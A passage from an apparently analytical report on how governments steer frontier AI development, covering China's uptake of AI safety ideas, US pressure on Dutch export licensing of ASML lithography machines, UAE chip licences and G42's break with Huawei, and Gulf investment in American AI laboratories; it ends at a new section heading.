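Ideas about the dangers of AI have also spread from the West to China, and for longer. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which helped to popularise the fear that people could lose control of advanced AI, appeared in Chinese soon after it was published in English. Zeng Yi signed an American nonprofit's May 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In March 2024 Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, met Chinese colleagues in Beijing, where they agreed on red lines for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

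Chinese institutions have adopted some AI safety ideas and methods. A national standards committee listed loss of human control as a risk in its September 2024 AI safety framework. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments similar to those Western companies made at an international summit in Seoul. Chinese engineers also train models with human feedback, a method that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed partly as safety research. They probably adopted it mainly because it makes models more useful, but it can also train models to comply with censorship.

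In February 2025, around the time of an international AI summit in Paris, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. They presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes founded by Britain, the United States and others. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and seems to have done more to represent China abroad than to test models. The word "development" in its name reflects a Chinese priority that does not appear in the names of the British and American institutes.

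A suspicious official in Beijing could use these facts to write a report much like Lyman's. It would describe foreign books, foreign scientists on Chinese platforms and a Chinese institution modelled on Western ones, all tending to make Chinese developers more cautious while American companies raced ahead. Each item would be accurate, but together they would not show that a foreign state was steering Chinese AI development. Bostrom and Russell were not acting for a government, and the Chinese founders had their own reasons to copy the foreign institutes. Copying them gave China a place in international discussions of AI safety.

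Open persuasion by private people therefore doesn't count as steering, even if it changes a decision, but a government's open request can. In 2023 the British government invited China to its AI safety summit and asked it to sign a joint declaration. This was a specific request to people with power over Chinese policy, so it satisfies direction and access. However, there is no clear example of China's signature changing what a Chinese laboratory trained or released.

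Xue's appearance in the Capitol is harder to classify. He holds an official advisory title, but he is also a professor with a long record of work on AI governance, and Time magazine has listed both him and Zeng among the most influential people in AI. If Chinese officials sent him to ask for a particular American decision, his speech was an attempt at steering, even though everyone in the room knew who he was. If he came as a scholar, his speech was no different from Russell's in Beijing. Audiences who know about a speaker's official title can take it into account, but X users could not do this with the accounts posing as Americans.

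## Washington, The Hague and the sale of chipmaking machines to China

The American government has also tried to limit China's compute, and much of that effort has depended on the Netherlands. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the circuits on advanced chips. Since 2018 American officials have repeatedly asked the Dutch government, which licenses ASML's exports, to block some of the company's sales to China. The United States is therefore pressing another state's licensing authority, whose decisions matter for frontier AI mainly because they affect Chinese developers.

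### What ASML's machines do

Lithography is the stage of chipmaking that determines how small the parts of a chip can be. A machine shines light on a mask, which carries the pattern for one layer of the circuit, and lenses or mirrors project a smaller image onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The factory etches the pattern, adds material and repeats the process for the next layer, often dozens of times. Finer patterns fit more transistors into the same area, so the chip can do more calculations with the same electricity.

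The smallest feature that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

smallest feature = k × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k depends on the factory's process but cannot fall below 0.25. ASML's most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre). They hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, a technique called immersion lithography, which raises the aperture to 1.35. If k is 0.27, the smallest feature is about 39 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines have a standard aperture of only 0.33, but their wavelength is 13.5 nanometres, so the same k gives a smallest feature of about 11 nanometres.

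A factory can print finer patterns with a DUV machine by exposing the same layer several times, shifting the pattern slightly each time. Four exposures take about four times as much machine time as one, and each adds a chance of misalignment. Asia Times reports that the NXT:1980Di, an older machine that ASML designed for 38-nanometre features, can make 28- and 14-nanometre chips this way. (Chip names like "14-nanometre" refer to a generation and no longer measure any part of the chip.) SMIC, China's biggest chipmaking specialist, reportedly used ASML's DUV machines in 2023 to make a 7-nanometre phone chip for Huawei.

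Manufacturers use EUV for chips of the 5-nanometre generation and below, Flaherty writes in *ASML sees export controls on latest DUV lithography equipment*. A country without EUV machines can still make AI chips, but they will probably be older designs that cost more to produce. The added cost is greatest for large AI chips, because a large chip is more likely than a small one to contain a flaw. Nikon of Japan also makes immersion DUV machines, but ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines.

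### The EUV licence that lapsed in 2019

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine, worth about $150 million, to a Chinese customer that the press later identified as SMIC. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* describes what followed, mostly from anonymous sources. American defence officials met their Dutch counterparts to discuss the security risks, and meetings took place at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. In early June 2019 Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale. The licence expired unused on June 30. On July 18 Rutte visited the White House, where American officials gave him an intelligence report on what might happen if China acquired the technology. The Dutch government did not issue a new licence in the eight weeks after the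 expiry, the usual period for considering a renewal.

The White House meeting can't explain why the machine had not shipped by June 30, but the decision in question is the one not to renew the licence. The American campaign had begun well before that decision. The American ambassador confirmed it in January 2020, telling a Dutch newspaper, "We have made it very clear to the Dutch," according to DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020). He might have exaggerated his country's influence, but he had little reason to invent the request.

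The best evidence that the Dutch position changed is that the same government had approved the sale a year earlier. Profit does not explain the reversal, since ASML wanted to sell and the government had a commercial reason to let it. The intelligence report may have convinced Rutte, which would make this a case of persuasion, though persuasion can still be steering. Some doubt remains because the government never explained its decision. A foreign ministry spokeswoman said only that it had "sovereign discretion" over such licences.

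According to Reuters, the American government had to ask the Dutch government to stop the sale because it had looked for a legal way to do so itself and found none. Later accounts sometimes get this wrong. Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) attributes the block to American rules imposed in 2019.

### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

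American officials first tried a rule that lets the United States require a licence for many high-technology products shipped to China from other countries if American components make up more than 25% of their value. For a $150 million machine, that would be more than $37.5 million of parts. The Commerce Department audited the EUV machine and found that it fell below the threshold.

In October 2023 the department lowered the threshold to zero for certain foreign-made lithography machines going to factories that make advanced chips, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains. A single American part was now enough to bring such a machine under US export controls. But the rule exempted machines that the exporting country already controlled, so an ally that adopted its own licensing requirement could still decide for itself whether to allow a sale.

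Washington's other instrument, the foreign direct product rule, applies according to how a product is made. A machine with no American parts can fall under it if the manufacturer used American technology, software or tools. In December 2024 the Commerce Department's export control office added two versions for chipmaking equipment, which Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) summarises. The rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), also covers equipment containing components, such as chips, that nobody could have produced without American technology. Modern chipmaking machines contain many chips, most of which are made using American software and tools. The rules apply only to particular combinations of product, destination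 and customer, so they do not cover every such machine.

ASML can't easily ignore these rules because it has offices in the United States, its shares trade on NASDAQ, and it needs American parts. This gives Washington a chokepoint of the kind that Farrell and Newman describe, though the most important factory is in an ally's territory. So far Washington has mostly used its legal reach to bargain with that ally. When the December 2024 rules appeared, ASML evidently expected The Hague to decide whether its exports would be affected. According to Evertiq's *ASML assess the impact from updated export restrictions*, the company said that its DUV exports to the newly listed Chinese factories could be affected if the Dutch authorities made a similar security assessment.

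### The Dutch rules of 2023 to 2025

The United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, but Chinese factories could still buy from Dutch and Japanese companies. In January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding. For several weeks, according to TechHQ's *Chip war*, neither ally revealed what it had agreed to. On March 8 Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister, told parliament that new controls were coming. The same month, Japan announced that it would restrict exports of 23 types of equipment starting in July, according to *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*, by the Washington think tank CSIS.

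The Dutch rule, published on June 30, 2023, and in effect from September 1, required licences for ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion machines. "We've taken this step on national security grounds," Schreinemacher said in the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). The rule named no country, but when the government partly revoked a licence for two of the newer models around the end of the year, a small number of customers in China were affected, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).

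The NXT:1980Di remained outside the Dutch rule, but Washington's zero threshold of October 2023 brought it under American control when the buyer was an advanced factory (Bits&Chips, 2023). On September 7, 2024, the Netherlands extended its licensing to the 1970i and 1980i, so ASML had to apply to The Hague instead of Washington for those machines. *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools* (Tom's Hardware) describes this as the Dutch taking back control.

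That expansion can be read as Washington getting an ally to adopt a restriction it had first imposed alone, or as the Dutch taking back the power to decide each application. Both readings are probably right. The Dutch stressed that they were not banning exports, and Reinette Klever, by then the trade minister, said in the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that she had acted "for reasons of security". Because the machines already needed an American licence for the most sensitive destinations, the new rule changed who issued that licence more than what China could buy.

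On January 15, 2025, the Dutch announced a further expansion of their export controls, adding some measuring and inspection equipment from April 1. The American rules of December 2, 2024, had also added measuring equipment. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Klever* (2025), the Dutch change covered "only a very limited number of technologies and goods".

A week later Dick Schoof, the prime minister, spoke more frankly about the relationship than his ministers' press releases had. "The Biden administration pushed very hard," he said, and he expected President Trump to do the same, according to Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025). He also said the two countries were aligned on China policy.

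### What The Hague has refused

In April 2024 the Biden administration was reportedly asking the Dutch to stop companies from servicing machines that Chinese customers already owned. ASML's engineers maintain and repair these machines and update their software. More than two years later, the Netherlands and Japan still allowed such work, even in factories known to make advanced chips, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. American toolmakers are not allowed to do it, so they have a commercial reason, alongside any security argument, to want ASML under the same restriction.

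ChinaTalk also notes that the US executive branch has not substantively updated its own controls since December 2024, so much of the pressure now comes from members of Congress. In April 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, asked the secretary of state to curb ASML's DUV sales. He wrote that the company planned to start shipping some machines to China as early as that autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026).

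That month, members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The House version would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. It would also make refusal the default for licences to sell to or service the factories of SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Senate version allows an extension of up to 90 days, after which the Commerce Department might have to impose its own licensing requirements on foreign machines. The Netherlands would therefore have at most 240 days to make a decision it has avoided since 2024.

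The Dutch have fought the bill all year. The prime minister and two other ministers raised it when the Dutch king and queen visited the United States. In June the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, met the American commerce secretary and members of Congress (van Gerven, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*, 2026). In September the new prime minister, Rob Jetten, was confident of a compromise, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten* (2026). By November the Dutch foreign ministry was calling parts of the bill "unacceptable". On November 25 the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that the Dutch wanted to stop the bill from passing. Its sponsors still hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill.

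The Netherlands is itself trying to change American law in this dispute. Its ministers have said what they want, which shows direction, and have put it to the people who decide, which shows access. Nobody has shown that they have changed anything. The House bill dropped a blanket ban on one class of etching machine, but ASML's business is lithography, and the bill kept the ban on its DUV machines.

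China has also put pressure on The Hague. After the 2024 expansion, its commerce ministry said it was "dissatisfied" and warned the Dutch not to damage cooperation, according to Asia Financial's *China Slates US After Dutch Bow to ASML Chip Curbs Pressure*. A Chinese decree now allows countermeasures against foreign organisations that help apply another country's laws outside that country. The Dutch position on the MATCH Act suits Beijing, but it also suits ASML and the Dutch government, which dislikes being overruled. This overlap of interests is no better evidence of Chinese steering than a similar overlap with Washington would be of American steering.

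### Whether the Dutch would have acted anyway

Dutch ministers insist that the policy is their own. In written answers to parliament on May 12, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (Sjoerdsma, 2026), the trade minister said that every country is responsible for its own export controls. He called the Dutch approach "surgical" and said that national security was decisive. He added that European law requires the government to judge each application on its merits, without singling out a country. The Netherlands also shares its partners' general concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology, so agreeing with Washington does not necessarily mean obeying it. In June, Sjoerdsma (2026) repeated that the American bill conflicts with the principle that the Netherlands shapes its own policy.

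The form of the Dutch rules is weak evidence that The Hague acted for its own reasons rather than giving in to Washington. CSIS notes that the 2023 letter to parliament invoked the public security and human rights provisions of European export law, and that the Dutch notified the European Commission of the new controls. Officials who merely wanted to satisfy Washington could have done less, but a government that had given in would also have needed a proper legal basis.

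The order of events suggests American influence but doesn't prove it. The refusal of 2019 and the three Dutch measures that followed all came after American moves on much the same equipment. If the Dutch had reached each decision independently, they might sometimes have moved first or restricted something Washington had not raised. But allies share intelligence and may react to the same Chinese advances, which could include SMIC's 7-nanometre chip. Asia Times places the 2023 Dutch rule after that chip, but the Dutch published the rule on June 30, and the Huawei phone containing the chip appeared in late August. The chip therefore can't explain the original rule, though it might help to explain the 2024 expansion.

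The Dutch refusal to stop ASML from servicing machines in China is more informative. Repairing a machine in an advanced Chinese factory raises much the same security problem as selling that factory another one, so if security alone decided Dutch policy, The Hague would probably treat the two more alike. If it simply did as Washington asked, it would have stopped the servicing in 2024. Ministers seem to weigh security, American pressure and ASML's income against one another, and to refuse restrictions when the cost to ASML rises steeply. American pressure probably did affect their decisions to accept less costly restrictions.

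In June 2026 Bloomberg reported American concern that EUV technology might have reached China despite the export controls. A member of the Dutch parliament asked whether the controls should be open to partners' warnings but not steered by unproven allegations or foreign pressure. Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, answered only "Ja" ("Yes"). Any minister would have given that answer, whether or not foreign pressure had shaped the controls. Schoof's remark that the Americans pushed very hard is stronger evidence, because it was awkward for a government that described its controls as its own.

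An assessment by the Dutch intelligence services from before the American campaign would be a better test. If it had recommended blocking EUV sales in 2017, the Americans might only have strengthened one side of an argument within the Dutch government, though that would not explain why the government granted a licence in 2018. If the services had seen no great risk until Washington supplied its report, the evidence that Washington steered the decision would be close to conclusive.

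The 2019 refusal meets all four conditions for steering about as well as a case can without internal Dutch documents. The 2023 rule probably counts as steering too, though it came out of a joint agreement and the Dutch may have wanted part of it. In 2024 the Dutch adopted a restriction that Washington had already imposed by law, so the pressure was clearer but the change was smaller. The 2025 expansion is too limited, and its origins are too unclear, to add much evidence of steering.

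None of this amounts to co-optation. Dutch ministers defend the existing controls as their own policy, which is one sign of co-optation. But Dutch officials also spent 2026 lobbying Congress against extending those controls, which they would be unlikely to have done if they had adopted the American view.

### Sales, stockpiles and substitutes

The Dutch rules did not stop ASML's sales to China from growing. ASML's *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) predicted no material effect on its finances, and the company said much the same after the partial revocation. China's share of its sales rose and then began to fall:

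| Year | China's share of ASML's sales |
|---|---|
| 2021 | about 16% |
| 2023 | about 26% |
| 2024 | about 36% |
| 2025 | 29.1% |
| 2026 (company forecast) | about 20% |

The figure for 2021, the year before the American equipment controls, comes from Wikinews' *Netherlands set to further restrict semiconductor technology exports* (2023). Digital Pakistan, a news site, gives a range of 26% to 36% for the past three years, and a total of about €27 billion. Zhang gives 29.1% for 2025, so the two ends of the range should be for 2023 and 2024. The higher figure is probably for 2024, when Asia Financial reported in a headline that China was taking half of ASML's machines. Other reports give 33% for 2025, perhaps because they count only new machines and leave out servicing.

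Some of the growth was stockpiling. The Dutch announced their first rule nearly six months before it took effect, to give companies time to adapt, which also gave Chinese customers time to buy. CXMT and YMTC have bought enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The prospect of controls seems to have brought some purchases forward, which is the opposite of what Washington wanted. These purchases also make a new sales ban less effective. The forecast fall in 2026 may be partly because customers already have what they need.

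Revenue is a poor guide to how the controls affected Chinese AI, because a factory that can't buy the best machine may spend more on older ones. The refusal of EUV matters most for frontier compute. If SMIC had been able to buy EUV machines, which its foreign rivals use for their best chips, it might have had several years to learn to use them. Instead it has had to rely on repeated DUV exposures, which limit the quality and number of its chips. Chinese developers' shortage of compute is consistent with the lithography controls having a serious effect, but American limits on sales of Nvidia's chips also contribute to the shortage, and nobody knows how much of it is due to lithography.

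Washington's own chip sales complicate its request. Sjoerdsma has complained that the United States lets China buy certain advanced AI chips while asking its allies for tighter controls on the machines that make them. "That doesn't add up," he said, according to Global Times' *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML exposes 'America First'*. The Chinese state owns the newspaper and has reason to publicize quarrels between Washington and its allies, but the inconsistency he describes is real. Chinese developers that can buy good American chips have less need for SMIC's.

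The refusal to export EUV machines to China has lasted seven years, and IO+ reports that ASML has still not shipped one there. The restrictions on DUV machines have been less effective. SMIC produces 7-nanometre chips on machines of the NXT:2000i class, and more than 300 ASML systems operate in China. The most prominent domestic alternative is the SSA/800-10W, a scanner from the Shanghai company SMEE. Tom's Hardware says that its use in production is unconfirmed and that China has no domestic equivalent of ASML's immersion machines for volume manufacturing.

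The American government expects China to keep trying. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2024 that Beijing was responding to the controls by paying for research, new factories and domestic toolmakers. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, argued in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed this up. He has an interest in saying so, since he estimates that a full servicing ban would cost the company 14–15% of its revenue, or €4.6–4.9 billion at the 2025 level. But the argument is plausible, because a Chinese factory that expects to lose ASML's engineers has a strong reason to help a local supplier improve.

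Servicing is probably the strongest remaining lever. IO+ reports that without ASML's maintenance, the share of working chips from Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. American companies could also suffer. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that disrupting CXMT and YMTC would push up memory prices for servers while the United States is trying to build more AI capacity. China could also retaliate by restricting critical minerals.

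The American suspicion about EUV technology could matter because a complete machine in China would give engineers there something to study and copy, although they would still need suppliers for its lasers and mirrors. Sjoerdsma told parliament in July that the Dutch authorities were taking no enforcement action at that time, and would not say what evidence, if any, Washington had provided. ASML said it was committed to complying with the rules and had denied earlier rumours.

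## American chips and Gulf investment

The American government has tried to keep Dutch machines out of China, but its dealings with the Persian Gulf have mostly concerned sales of American chips. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) wants to host some of the world's largest AI data centres and depends on those chips to fill them. Gulf state funds have also bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which might give their governments some influence over those companies.

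Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE president's brother, holds several of the important posts on the Emirati side. He is the country's national security adviser and the chairman and controlling shareholder of G42, its main AI company. He also chairs MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that has put money into all three laboratories.

### G42's break with Huawei

G42 used to have extensive links with Chinese companies, including ByteDance, the genetics company BGI and Huawei, which is under American sanctions. The New York Times reported on these links in November 2023 and said that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had raised them with Sheikh Tahnoon at the White House that June. Weeks after the article, G42 announced that it was cutting ties with its Chinese suppliers. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024) quotes G42's chief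 executive, Peng Xiao, as telling the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides."

In April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to move its data platform to Microsoft's cloud.

Microsoft and G42 also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. The US and UAE governments advised on the text but are not parties to it. Microsoft said in November 2025 that the agreement requires both companies to meet or exceed American standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and customer checks. Microsoft also consulted Republican and Democratic members of Congress and changed the draft in response. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* likewise calls the standards binding.

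This looks like a fairly clear case of steering. If the New York Times is right, an American official raised G42's links to China with the man who controls the company about six months before it changed course. That would satisfy the criteria of direction and access. Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42* attributes the change to American worries that China could get advanced US technology through G42. In June 2024 Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the Microsoft deal a "positive development" because it had pushed Huawei out.

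G42 gave Bloomberg a commercial explanation, saying that it wanted to work with the most sophisticated AI companies, which were American. A company can usually buy its processors from one country and its network equipment from another, but G42 had to choose because Washington had made the company's Chinese ties an obstacle to getting American chips. Its commercial motive therefore depended on what the American government wanted.

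G42 has not built one of the most capable models, and its best-known model, Jais, is designed for Arabic. The change matters for frontier AI mainly because it made it possible for G42 to own and operate large amounts of compute. The change has also lasted under a new US president.

This case is closer to co-optation than the Dutch one. G42 has an American executive on its board and defends the partnership as its own strategy, but nobody knows whether it would keep to that strategy if the supply of American chips stopped. It is also hard to say that Washington won the company away from its home government, because its controlling shareholder, Sheikh Tahnoon, is a senior member of that government and could commit both. The break with Huawei may therefore have been one term of a bargain between allies.

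### The Abu Dhabi campus

President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, and the American and Emirati governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation centred on a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 is working with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank on a 1-gigawatt cluster there called Stargate UAE. In January 2026 G42 expected chips for the first 200 megawatts within months, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026).

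The licences came more slowly than the announcements. Months after Trump's visit, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had still not issued any, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*. Microsoft then received the new administration's first licence, and Smith predicted that Microsoft's security work would lead to approval for G42.

| Date | Recipient in the UAE | Amount approved |
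|---|---|---|
| Under President Biden | Microsoft | equivalent of 21,500 A100 chips |
| September 2025 | Microsoft | equivalent of 60,400 more A100 chips |
| November 19, 2025 | G42 | equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips |
| July 10, 2026 | G42, its subsidiary Core42, Emirati government agencies and eight American companies | no licence needed |

The A100 is an Nvidia chip from 2020, and one GB300 has the computing power of several A100s, so G42's allowance was considerably larger than Microsoft's. The November date comes from *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025). On the same day, the Commerce Department approved the same number of chips for Humain, a Saudi company.

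The July 2026 rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), went much further by letting listed companies receive advanced AI chips without a licence. The eight American companies on the list are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic is not among them, though Microsoft already uses the chips it has in the UAE to offer customers Anthropic's models. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) links the rule both to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran and to revenue for American technology companies.

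Under the rule, G42 and Core42 lose their place on the list on April 6, 2027, unless they become American companies or the Commerce Department approves them again. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reported that export control experts had never seen such a requirement and did not know what would satisfy it. G42 might only have to register in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares to an American company. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about such a sale.

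If G42 does become American, its case will no longer be co-optation as defined earlier. The company will have changed its legal form and perhaps its home government, so Washington would not need to influence it from outside. The UAE would have given up its leading AI company to keep its supply of chips, which would show how strong a chokepoint those chips are.

### How a chip licence works abroad

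American export law applies to a chip even after it leaves the United States. The rules cover re-exports to other countries and transfers within the UAE, so an Emirati company may need American permission to pass a chip to another company in the UAE, much as ASML may need it to sell a machine with American parts. Exporters apply for licences to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which can attach conditions. Microsoft says its licences include conditions on cybersecurity and national security.

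The public knows little about the terms of G42's approval. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* mentions only "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS was still discussing with the companies when the approvals were announced. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raises the idea of publicising the terms. Until they are public, outsiders can't judge how much control they give Washington.

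BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the Emirati authorities to stop smugglers from diverting goods, but the companies do much of the daily checking themselves. Microsoft, for example, has to apply the assurance agreement to G42, which it partly owns and sells services to. Microsoft could lose its own access to chips in the UAE after a serious breach, so it has good reason to be careful, but it also has reason not to embarrass G42.

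Smuggling is only part of the problem, because customers can use chips remotely. Counting the servers in a building can show that none is missing, but not who is renting them or what those customers are training. The assurance agreement therefore requires checks on customers. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, doubts that the UAE's record as an ally shows it can keep a data centre secure.

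The main penalty for breaking the conditions is probably the loss of future chips. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a data centre needs new ones to stay at the frontier. The July rule weakened this penalty for companies on the list, since BIS no longer has to approve each shipment. Those companies must still follow restrictions on military and other sensitive uses. For G42, the expiry date in April 2027 restores some of Washington's bargaining power.

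### Emirati money and the Trump family

On January 16, 2025, four days before President Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and other investors agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company the Trump family had recently started. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation carried in the Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Separately, MGX used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange.

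Sheikh Tahnoon was seeking American chips for G42 throughout this period. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat, said the arrangement might be "an illegal pay-to-play scheme". The White House denied any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with Trump family members or World Liberty executives. His denial covers only his own conversations, and more senior officials could have made a decision of this size.

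The press investigations established that the payment happened and that chip approvals followed, but not that the payment caused the approvals. The New York Times examined the Binance investment and the 2025 chip agreement and found no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one for the other. A ruler who wanted general goodwill from the new president could have bought the same shares without expecting a particular favour. The buyers kept the purchase quiet, which makes an improper bargain somewhat more likely, though private investors often do the same.

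Other evidence suggests that the UAE would have received some chips anyway. The Biden administration had licensed chips for Microsoft's Emirati data centres before Sheikh Tahnoon bought into World Liberty. Saudi Arabia's Humain received the same allowance as G42 on the same day, which would be odd if the World Liberty money had determined the amount. The comparison is imperfect because Saudi investors have done business with the Trump family too. The UAE had also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and American technology companies wanted the sales.

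The war with Iran better explains the more generous rule of July 2026. The UAE had lobbied Washington against starting the war, but joined in after Iranian drones attacked it. Emirati officials then asked the White House directly for better treatment under the export rules, pointing out that India's trade benefits had improved after it became a Major Defense Partner in 2016. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the officials were received more favourably than before. According to the rule, the UAE played "a key role" in the American campaign.

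The Emirati government made a specific request, reached the people who could grant it and got a decision about a large amount of frontier compute. It probably steered American export policy in July 2026, though the administration was already moving in the same direction and might have adopted a similar rule later. Most of this was ordinary diplomacy between allies. A secret payment would make the same influence corrupt, but so far there is better evidence that the war affected the decision than that a payment did.

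Internal records from the Commerce Department might settle the question. If they showed that officials recommended refusing the chips and the White House overruled them after speaking to World Liberty's owners, the case for corruption would be strong. If they showed that the department drafted the approvals before anyone there knew of the investment, the payment would matter much less. Bank regulators took the risk of influence seriously. They let World Liberty open a bank but made Sheikh Tahnoon's investment vehicle promise not to interfere in its management, according to Minval Politika's *Шейх из Абу-Даби вложился в криптобанк семьи Трампа*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

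### What the Gulf funds own

The Gulf funds have invested in American laboratories mostly through very large funding rounds, alongside other investors.

| Laboratory | Gulf investors | MGX's known purchases |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority | joined a $20 billion round in January 2026 |
| Anthropic | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority, Abu Dhabi Investment Council | co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026, joined a $65 billion round in May and bought more at the stock market listing in November |
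| OpenAI | MGX | co-led a $122 billion round in March 2026 |

The sums are the totals raised from all investors. Most of the information comes from *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026), an article in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National that relies partly on an MGX spokesperson. The spokesperson said that MGX was one of Anthropic's largest institutional investors and had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its stake at the end of the first day's trading, November 19. A gain of that size means the stake was worth more than $20 billion that day. The shares fell about 8.5% the next day.

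The National gives no percentages or voting rights, but the size of each round limits the stake MGX could have bought in it. Anthropic valued itself at $380 billion after the February round, so even an investor that supplied the whole $30 billion would have received only about 8% of the company. The same calculation for OpenAI's March round, at a valuation of $852 billion, gives about 14%. MGX shared both rounds with other investors and must have received much less in each, though it has also bought Anthropic shares at other times.

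None of the three laboratories appears to have given a Gulf fund a board seat. Their structures also limit shareholders' power. Anthropic set up a trust that can choose a majority of its directors, and the trust's members have no financial stake in the company. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the board of its commercial arm. Elon Musk controlled xAI, which has since merged with SpaceX. Microsoft, by contrast, got a seat on G42's board for $1.5 billion, a small fraction of what MGX's Anthropic stake is worth.

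### Amodei's memo

In July 2025 WIRED published a message that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had sent to staff. He wrote that the company planned to seek investment from the UAE and Qatar and admitted that this would probably enrich "dictators". He disliked the idea, but thought it was difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without some of it Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier.

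Amodei wanted a purely financial investment that gave the investors no control. He still opposed building large training clusters in the Gulf, because he thought it dangerous for authoritarian governments to have powerful AI hardware. He also saw that the money might weaken that position. If investors hinted that they would put more into later rounds, they would gain some soft power, and Anthropic might find their requests harder to refuse. He planned to raise what he could without making concessions, and to say no if the investors asked for any.

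Two months later, Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority among the investors in a $13 billion round, and MGX invested in February 2026. An Abu Dhabi state fund had already bought Anthropic shares in 2024 from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, although Anthropic had reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers for the same shares.

The memo is good evidence about Anthropic's motives because Amodei wrote it for his own staff and it was embarrassing when it leaked. It shows that he needed capital to keep up with competitors. It doesn't show that a Gulf government had told him to do anything, or whether Anthropic kept to his conditions. The company's absence from the July 2026 chip list fits his opposition to Gulf clusters, but the company may never have applied. If Anthropic now began to support such clusters, Gulf influence and the company's growing need for compute would both be possible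 reasons.

### How a minority shareholder could steer a laboratory

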